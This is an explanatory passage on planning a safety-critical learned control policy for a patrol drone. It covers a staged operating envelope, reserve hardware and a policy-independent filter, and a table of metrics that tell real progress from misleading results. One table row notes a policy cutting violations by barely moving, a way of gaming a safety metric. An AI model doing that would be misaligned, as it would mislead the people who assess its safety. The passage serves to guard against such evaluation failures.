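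Planners can count on cheaper simulation, more automated test writing and better proofs about small pieces of code, because all of these exist today. They can also reasonably expect better filters for known hazards. Proofs about a camera-based policy in open country, reliable detection of unfamiliar conditions and lasting protection against opponents are much less certain, so the programme should still produce a useful aircraft without any of them.

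Designers can hedge by basing the first operating envelope on methods that already work and widening it as methods improve. The patrol drone could enter service with midday flights over closed ground, then add dawn flights if its camera improves. The designers would need to include spare computing power, room for a second position sensor, and a filter that does not depend on the policy. These add cost and weight, but adding them to a finished aircraft would usually cost more.

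The planner also needs measurements that separate real progress from better publicity:

| Measurement | Sign of progress | Misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| Violations and reward on fixed tasks, with ten seeds and an independent team | Fewer violations at the same reward | Fewer violations because the robot barely moves |
| Violation-free missions in conditions left out of training | A small drop from the training conditions | A high score in the training simulator |
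| Computing that a newly trained attacker needs to beat the whole system | A rise from one version to the next | Success against a stored list of old attacks |
| Difference between predicted and measured safety margins in flight | A small difference in manoeuvres new to the simulator | Agreement on the flights used to tune it |
| Staff time needed to recheck a retrained policy | Less time, with planted faults still found | Less time because the team skipped checks |

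The programme should take the first measurements now and repeat them before it finalises the design. If the figures have barely improved by then, the planner should keep the narrower envelope and spend the remaining money on the filter and its sensors.
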